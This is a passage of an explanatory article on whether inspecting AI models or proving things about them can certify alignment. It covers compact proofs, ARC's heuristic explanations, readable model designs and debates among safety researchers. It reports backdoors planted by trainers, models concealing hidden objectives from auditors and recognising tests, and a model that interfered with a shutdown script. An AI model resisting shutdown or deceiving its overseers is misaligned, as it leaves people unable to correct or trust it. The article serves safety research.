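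This objection matters most for claims that a model lacks something. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. They could find the second use only because their texts included it. Filan's example of a dangerous trigger was the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody knew in 2020. If a neuron had responded to those factors as well as to Colorado, it would have looked like a neuron for Colorado on any text that existed then.

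## Could inspecting a model ever amount to a proof?

In the strictest sense, a certificate needs a stated property, a stated range of inputs and an argument that anyone can check. Passing 400 sycophancy questions gives only statistical confidence. But a developer could prove something about the 817 questions in TruthfulQA if the model always gives the same reply to the same input. The developer would challenge each correct answer with each of ten fixed phrases, which takes at most 8,170 conversations. If the model never backs down, the record of those conversations is a proof that it never will, but only for those questions and phrases. The developer doesn't need to understand the model to produce this proof.

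For inspection to add anything, it would have to prove something about inputs that nobody has time to try.

### Picking the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used inspection to prove minimum levels of accuracy for some very small models. They trained 151 transformers (the type of network behind most language models), each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each proof shows that a model gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right.

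There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so the researchers could try them all. This brute-force proof gives each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model. Trying every input would be infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

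To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models operate. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. Given 5, 9, 12 and 3, it gives 12 about 41 times as much weight as 9 (the unrounded ratio cubed), so the model outputs 12. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

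They also proved that a model of this design must be right about an input if it is right about certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (5, 9, 12, 3), the simpler inputs include (5, 5, 12, 3) and (9, 9, 12, 3). The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The resulting proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but it guarantees an average accuracy of only 95.3%.

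Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The ones that produce even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations, such as the rule that larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
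| Avoid going through the numbers three at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining error terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part and bound the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee shrinks because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 20 unexplained parts of the network each move the lead up or down by 1 point. If each part is equally likely to move it either way, independently of the others, together they will wipe out the lead only about 2% of the time. But unless the proof rules out all 20 moving it down, it has to allow for a lead of −10 and count the input as a mistake.

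Similarly, when Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices (grids of weights) separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up.

Still, the experiment showed that understanding a model can shorten a proof about it. It also gave a way to grade an explanation, because among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models that followed the simple attention rule more closely. The mathematical part of each proof holds for any model of this design, so the researchers only had to rerun the calculation for each of the 151 models.

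However, an accuracy guarantee doesn't guarantee safety. A model that is right on at least 95.3% of 17 million inputs could still be wrong on nearly 800,000, and an attacker can choose which ones to use. With 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs, even 99.9999% accuracy would allow 10⁴⁶⁹³ failures. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove a general version of this for simple circuits and transformers. They also show that adding a single gate to a circuit can make the number of examples needed to certify its exact behaviour grow exponentially with input length.

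### Larger models

The proofs have been useful for comparing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) addressed a dispute about how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. The paper turned both its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and the new explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs.

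But people had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The proof moves through the network and keeps a running limit on the crosscoder's error:

limit after a layer = K × limit before it + new error

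K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two activations. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the upper bound on the total error after ten layers is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102. The real error may be tiny, but the proof can't guarantee an error below that bound.

The researchers tested the idea on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They got a meaningful guarantee for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. They made the crosscoder easier to use in a proof by training it so that one feature dominates at each neuron. The dominant feature's average share rose from 30% to 80%, while reconstruction error grew by 20%. So researchers can train an explanation partly for provability, although here that was not nearly enough.

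In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved a more limited result, an upper bound on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the real activations when someone replaces words with synonyms. They worked mostly with GPT-2, a small, old language model. For each word, they drew a boundary around the numerical representations of its synonyms, then used a verifier to bound the error across a whole region of activations instead of at a few tested points.

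The limits were loose, especially in later layers. Training the autoencoder with the proof in mind tightened the limit at one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the most active. Part of the problem was the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

Verifiers also can't yet follow a range of inputs through a full language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore had to build each layer's region from activations collected at that layer, and the separate guarantees don't combine into one for the whole model. Their result is progress on proving that an explanation is accurate, but an auditor would need a further argument to show that the model behaves well.

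### Does mathematics rule it out?

Some researchers argue that certifying alignment is impossible in principle, usually on the basis of Rice's theorem. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to what a program does, not how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that a procedure can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, but that safety depends on the program's behaviour.

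In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that there is no general method for deciding whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They think developers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture instead of imposing it on a finished model.

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to one finite network. If the length of the input is limited, the network has finitely many possible inputs, and trying them all would settle any question about its outputs. A language model has too many possible inputs for this to work in practice, but it isn't logically impossible. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that works for every program. Programmers do prove things about particular programs, often by writing them in a way that makes the proof easier.

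The theorem becomes relevant again when a model is part of an agent. An agent runs the model repeatedly, saves notes and executes code the model wrote. If the agent's memory can grow without limit, the whole system can carry out any computation, so no general procedure can check its behaviour.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) constructs a network only four neurons wide that, when run repeatedly on its own output, can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's memory in the digits of its numbers, so it needs more precision than real hardware has. Real computers also have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them either. But an agent with a hard drive has so many possible states that this exemption is little help to an auditor.

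Other results concern how hard it is to check finite networks. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that deciding whether two simplified transformers always give the same output takes, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with their size. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues from many such results that certifying a system for open-ended use is generally infeasible. He acknowledges that these results describe the worst case and don't show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. This concession is important because a developer needs a proof about one trained network, not a method that works for all of them.

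In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant flaws in some kinds of model so that no efficient inspection will detect them. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such flaws. But the result means that a certificate based only on the finished weights may have to rely on assumptions about who trained the model and how.

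### Best guesses instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs fail because they must allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones. Proving that things are unrelated is often very hard. When ARC wrote this in 2024, for example, mathematicians expected a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros but couldn't prove it.

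ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which treats things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. In the example with 20 unexplained parts, the estimate would be that the right answer keeps its lead about 98% of the time. When ARC tried the approach on the number-picking models, the estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved guarantees were.

ARC also proposed a way to score these explanations, which it calls surprise accounting. Imagine a circuit with eight on-off inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, or 256 bits. Suppose you notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which gives "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. That observation costs 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is

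256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits

for a total of about 107. If you then notice that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other half, the output has to be "true". Describing this pattern in full costs 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so it is a much better explanation. In this case it is also a proof, but a heuristic explanation doesn't have to be one.

But a heuristic explanation can be overturned by a connection nobody has noticed. This is a serious problem if a model has learned to hide something. It could be worse if someone has scrambled the weights so that studying them reveals no more than running the model would. Mike Winer of ARC says ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC would therefore need access to the training run, which an auditor with only the finished model doesn't have.

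In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which was to estimate a network's average output at least as well as random testing can at the same cost. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of why this could matter for safety. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each chance separately with about three million tests in total, then multiply:

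10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who only watches for the catastrophe itself would need about 10¹⁸ tests. ARC expects the explanation to be in a formal language and perhaps as long as the network. An algorithm would use it, so no person would have to understand it.

ARC now has a method that beats random testing on simple networks, on average over random weights. Trained networks contain much more structure, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single interesting example of how to find such structure and use it to improve an estimate. ARC also requires its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that they never rely on untested cases resembling tested ones, but it has not formally defined the term.

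Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems but can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

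Critics also doubt that the explanations would capture a plan to deceive. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that such a plan may not affect how well a model does in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. ARC would need a method that always explains scheming without wasting effort on everything else that is irrelevant to performance. In a later comment, someone who had returned to ARC claimed that the answers to such questions were much clearer in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting.

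### Proving things about the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, keep the demand for a quantitative guarantee but apply it to the AI's effects on the world. Their proposal needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally the verifier gives a proof, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm would also count.

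Nobody needs to understand the AI if the verifier can check each action it proposes. Inspection might still help, for example by extracting an algorithm from a network so that engineers can rewrite it as ordinary software and verify the software.

The guarantee depends on the world model, which may be wrong. Suppose there is at most a 0.1% chance at each step that it is wrong, and a proof covers 1,000 steps. The guarantee then holds in the real world with a probability of only

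(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but a model accurate enough for an AI to plan with could be too complicated for people to check. The researchers doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and suggest instead allowing for a wide range of human behaviour and proving safety for all of it.

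Großmann gives an example that is hard for any world model to handle. An AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same work could now help someone make a weapon. The world model may have contained no mistake that anyone could have found at the time.

The proposal looks much stronger for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI translation of computer code with a proof that the new program does the same thing as the old one. In both cases, people can define failure fairly precisely.

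### Cheap proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the work of writing proofs. That prediction now looks good, because by 2026 AI systems could produce long computer-checked proofs cheaply. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because the program that checks it can be a few hundred lines of code written by people.

This removes one obstacle to compact proofs, since people no longer need to work out every strategy by hand. An AI might also find reasons people have missed for why a network's errors don't build up. But it can't prove a false statement, and a true one may have no proof short enough to write down. A better prover won't help if the only way to show that a network never does something is to go through most of its 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

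Proofs that take little effort are more immediately useful for checking a model's outputs. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system return each answer with a machine-checkable proof. People could then rely on the answer even if they couldn't follow the AI's reasoning. A model with bad goals could still supply a valid proof, so the proof would certify only the answer. The method also requires a formal definition of a correct answer, which people can write for a sorting program but not for divorce advice.

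Another kind of guarantee concerns the computer that runs the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for processing encrypted data and showing that only servers proven trustworthy can read it. Related cryptographic methods can prove that a particular output came from a particular model, although generating the proof typically takes at least a thousand times as much computation as running the model.

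These methods certify where data can be read or which computation ran, but not what the model will do. A deceptive model can run exactly as specified. The methods could still support an audit by showing that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

### What would the proof have to say?

Gross and colleagues could prove something about their models because "the largest of these four numbers" has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of "aligned".

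Even "harmless" is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm would be easier to define, but a capable system might satisfy a rule based on it and still do harm.

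"What people intend" is no easier to define. Großmann notes that it could refer to people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which often conflict, and that aligning a model more closely with one can make it less aligned with another. Values also change over time, and AI systems may help change them. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, which seems more realistic than looking for one correct set of values. Großmann agrees, but replies that somebody then has to define a fair process.

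ARC's own plan has the same gap. To train a model against an estimate of its bad behaviour, ARC would need a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and says ARC is years away from being able to test possible solutions. Until someone has such a function, a proof can at best certify narrower properties, such as an agent never writing to a file outside a permitted folder.

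## Would building models to be readable change the answer?

The intrinsic approach to interpretability restricts what training can produce so that people can read the result. Filan hoped for something like this when he suggested training networks to be transparent with little or no loss in performance.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for readable models is about courts and hospitals rather than chatbots. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to building a model that nobody can follow and then a second model to explain it. She pointed out that the explanation can't be completely faithful, because then it could replace the original. And if an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, people can't rely on it in any particular case.

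Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of the entries contain a typo, about 73% of the forms will have at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A much simpler model was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

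An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list of rules is very hard in general, but CORELS found it for this dataset in under a minute.

Rudin called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators could forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

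Critics usually reply that her examples are small and tidy. Rudin herself says the myth is most clearly false for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. Shah agreed that people should use readable models for such tasks, but doubted that the argument extended to recognising images or speech, let alone to general AI. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks so that small decision trees could imitate them. On a speech-recognition task, the network had an AUC of about 0.95 and the tree only about 0.75.

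For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts of training photographs. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of other clay-coloured sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But they are only partly readable, because you can see which two heads the network compared and not how it learned to judge them similar.

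### Removing most of the connections

A language model has no short list of meaningful inputs, so a readable design has to simplify the network itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, sorts them by five principles, including sparsity and matching parts of the model to human concepts.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the weights that were largest in magnitude in each matrix. With a limit of two weights out of four, for example, (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −1.2) would become (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The researchers started with all the weights and gradually tightened the limit,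 until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. That loss roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86% (e^−0.15). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

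One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake. The successful prediction is strong evidence that the explanation was right, because the researchers hadn't used those inputs to find the circuit.

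But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day. More complicated behaviour would produce much larger circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work by explaining weights one at a time. A substantial share of the remaining weights passed its tests, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

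The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better engineering could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues think their method is unlikely ever to be efficient enough for frontier models. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes both problems as unsolved.

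Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest building a sparse model in this way for one important behaviour, such as deception. This would take less compute, but Rudin's objection applies again, because the readable model is only an explanation of the model people use.

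### Labelling the last step

A less demanding design changes only the network's last step to make it readable. The largest language model of 2026 designed to be readable appears to be Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced it in February as able to trace any token it generates to the input, human concepts and its training data.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. Guide Labs first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model learned to predict these labels as well as the text, and its final activations have to pass through a layer that splits them into three parts:

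h = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Steerling learns the unlabelled concepts for itself, and there are about three times as many of them as labelled ones. Its score for each possible word is the sum of the contributions from the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the remainder. If the word "goal" has a score of 5, for example, the concept "football" might contribute 3.2, "sports news" 1.1, the unlabelled concepts 0.5 and the remainder 0.2. Steerling uses these sums to choose its words, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a similar list for a model that learned to work without it.

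Guide Labs compared Steerling's average scores on standard tests with those of ordinary open models of similar size. Instruction training is the later stage that teaches a model to answer requests.

| Model | Before instruction training (%) | After instruction training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
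| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scores about 6 points below the other models' average before instruction training and about 12 points below it afterwards. Guide Labs points out that the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so readability may not be the cause of the gap. But all of these models are far weaker than the best ones of 2026.

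A fairer test is to train the same design with and without the concept layer. Guide Labs did this with small models over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. It makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters and would be under 1% of a frontier model's. These results make labelled concepts look much more practical than sparse weights, although Steerling did slightly worse than the trend from the small models predicted (a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61).

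Steerling needs fewer resources partly because much less of it is readable. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that choose the concepts are opaque, so you can learn that the concept "football" led to the word "goal", but not why the model chose that concept. After instruction training, the concept layer accounted for about 89% of the model's predictions, but that figure includes unlabelled concepts. Labels can also be incomplete. In one example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender.

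A critic, in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, worried that this kind of training could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect at the last step, where they contribute directly to the choice of word. But the earlier layers could determine the answer without relying on the concepts, then activate whichever ones are needed to produce it.

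### Does a large choice of models include a readable one?

Rudin bases her optimism on the fact that many different models often perform about equally well on the same data. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that, if the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can read.

Filan cited a similar argument, and Shah compared it to inferring that some NBA players must be short because there are so many players. Filan found a short one, Muggsy Bogues, who was 1.60 metres tall and played until 2001, but conceded that a large set of models may not include a readable one. The shortest player at the time of their exchange was 1.75 metres tall, about the median for American men. Basketball teams select for playing ability, which tends to go with height. If ability in models similarly conflicts with readability, the most capable models may all be hard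 to read.

The evidence is mixed on how serious this conflict is. The drawbacks of sparse weights suggest it is serious, although they might only mean that zeroing weights is a poor way to search for readable models. Cammarata's image classifier became much more readable without growing, which suggests the conflict is milder.

Madsen and colleagues see the same variety among models as a problem, because an explanation of one model may not apply to another that is equally good but works differently inside. A fixed library of concepts at least gives auditors the same labels for every model, which could make checks easier to reuse. But Rudin's argument doesn't imply that the readable models in the set are aligned.

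### A readable model can still be a bad one

The researchers understood the bracket circuit well enough to predict when it would fail, but it still failed. The three-rule model of arrests is even easier to read, and it predicts that every 19-year-old man will be arrested again, whatever his record. People can see this rule and object to it, which they couldn't do with COMPAS. They still have to decide what a better model would do and find a way to get one.

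Readability can make a check more reliable. In the earlier calculations, if training works 20% of the time, cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% raises the chance that a passing model is aligned from 70% to 96%. But if training works only 1% of the time, about half of the models that pass are misaligned even with the 1% miss rate, so developers need a sound training method as well as the inspection.

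Building a model to be readable could also make it cheaper to inspect. The image classifier in Shah's estimate cost $50 to train and $2.5 million to study. If a sparse version cost 1,000 times as much to train but took a sixteenth of the work to understand, the total for training and study would fall to about $206,000. But for a model that costs $100 million to train, even a hundredfold increase in training cost would add $9.9 billion, which is hard to justify unless understanding the ordinary model would cost more than that.

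Readable models might also be easier to correct. Guide Labs says that adjusting a model's concepts, or steering, could replace thousands of safety training examples. In its tests on random concepts, about a third at first never responded to steering at any strength. After Guide Labs trained the model to respond, a judge model scored steered text 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality, on a scale from 0 to 2. Overall, this was about as good as naming the concept in the prompt had been before the extra training. These results make steering a usable control, but they are weak evidence that it could make a model safe.

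Madsen and colleagues also suggest that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to make a decision. This would give developers more control, but it could teach the model to move unwanted reasoning into the unlabelled concepts or the remainder. Some of that reasoning might be there already, because Steerling's library consists mostly of document topics. A goal such as pleasing the people who rate the model's answers might have no label. An auditor who suspected such a goal would have to work out what the unlabelled concepts meant after training, just as with an ordinary model.

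## What other evidence is needed before calling a model safe?

Inspection may be necessary to certify a model even if it isn't enough on its own. Suppose model A always tells the truth, and model B tells the truth unless a certain phrase appears in the conversation. If no test question contains the phrase, both models give the same answers, so an auditor needs another kind of evidence to pass A and fail B. The two models in *Telling FIBS* denied having a hidden goal in ways that looked alike, which suggests that this problem can occur in practice.

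This argument shows that test answers aren't enough, but it doesn't show that the missing evidence has to come from inside the model. Training records could provide it, as they did for most of the successful teams in the hidden-objectives game. Developers could also use the model only where a lie would do little harm, in which case they might not need to know whether they had A or B.

The same argument applies to inspection. Two models can give identical readings on every available tool and still differ in a part that none of the tools covers. Many internal differences are also harmless. For example, two models can add numbers by different methods and get the same answers. An auditor who finds a difference still has to work out whether it could ever affect the models' behavior. Inspection is therefore most valuable when there are no good alternatives, such as when nobody knows which training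 data to search and a single lie could be catastrophic.

### Amodei's brain scan

The best-known case for inspection is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from how they answer, but you couldn't rely on it.

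Amodei's long-term aim was a "brain scan" for AI with a high chance of finding many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model to diagnose a problem, treat it, and then scan it again to see whether the treatment is working, much as a doctor uses an MRI. The second scan is a fair test only if the treatment has not taught the model to pass scans.

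He acknowledged that this was far off. Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of them. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

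Anthropic had not reached that goal by December 2026. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents, and even with a natural language autoencoder, automated auditors usually missed a planted objective without access to the training data. Success would also be hard to verify, because showing that a tool detects most of a model's problems requires a fairly complete list of those problems from another source.

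The work has also moved away from the check-up that Amodei described. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate models that have misbehaved, because these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to catch misalignment that models don't put into words, and to anticipate how training will affect alignment. These are useful aims, and the last could help developers produce better models. But investigating a known failure is much easier than scanning a new model for any possible problem.

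### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind answered Amodei's argument in May 2025. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He now thought that this reasoning applied a strict standard to behavioural tests and a lenient one to interpretability. Internal tools leave errors and can misdescribe what they read, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda saw no reason to think these problems were easier to solve than those of behavioural tests. (He later noted that Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path.)

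He also thought people underestimated what they could learn without looking inside a model. They could edit its written reasoning so that it seems to have decided it isn't being tested, then see what it does. They could also ask many copies the same question, while the copies can't coordinate, and look for contradictions. He doubted that methods of either kind, whether or not they look inside, would be highly reliable for a system much smarter than people, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and he thought a mixture of imperfect methods could still do a lot of good with less powerful systems.

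Nanda described a behavioural investigation in a July 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. A model working through maths problems had interfered with a script that would have shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Nanda had worried that this was a real case of an AI protecting itself. His team read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the maths. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. When asked, it even accepted being deleted and replaced once it had finished. The team tested their explanation by changing the instructions and did not need tools for inspecting the model's internals.

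He also described how people can draw too much from an internal experiment. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit had apparently added a very strong new association without removing the old fact, because the model would also say that Barack Obama was born in Rome after someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower. The original experiment had shown that the edit had wide effects, but a change to a stored fact was only one of several explanations that fitted its results.

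Nanda's position seems the most reasonable on the evidence so far, but it doesn't make the two kinds of method interchangeable. His shutdown investigation worked because the model wrote down its reasons and had no apparent motive to hide them. In the Mythos 5 incident, auditors also ran careful behavioural experiments but still could not determine what the model had believed.

### A more sceptical view, three years later

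Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, was more skeptical. He argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He considered auditing a model for deception "out of reach". Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

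Some of these criticisms are now out of date. Segerie wrote that, as far as he knew, interpretability had taught nobody anything about deception. Since then, auditors have used interpretability tools to find a planted objective that a model had learned to conceal, and to find signs that released models represented a situation as a possible test when their output didn't mention one. He also complained that researchers mostly used interpretability after the fact. OpenAI's bracket circuit is now a clear counterexample, because it let researchers predict a failure they had not yet seen.

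His prediction about how people would discover deception has held up better. He thought that if Google DeepMind announced finding deception in a model, it would probably have used ordinary prompting rather than interpretability alone. Anthropic found its most serious incidents by searching transcripts, and the best tools in AuditBench worked by prompting the model.

Segerie also rejected the hope of listing everything a model represents and checking the list for danger. If part of a network responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Auditors of Mythos Preview had the same difficulty with representations of concealment. The most worrying properties, such as skill at hacking, are abilities of the whole system.

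A harder point to answer, which Segerie took from Hubinger, is that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but it would do something if it were put in one. Similarly, a model that has never had the chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might make one as soon as it got the chance. An auditor who could read its current thoughts perfectly would correctly find no such plan. To predict what the model would do, the auditor would have to understand how it forms plans, or put it in a situation that it believes is a real opportunity. The second option is difficult because models can recognise tests.

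### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Much of the other evidence comes from the reasoning that models write down before they answer or act. This text does not always accurately describe what influenced the model. Nanda mentioned an experiment in which researchers asked a model whether magnesium or aluminium has the larger atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. The model sometimes gave inconsistent answers and argued for each without mentioning that the order had influenced it.

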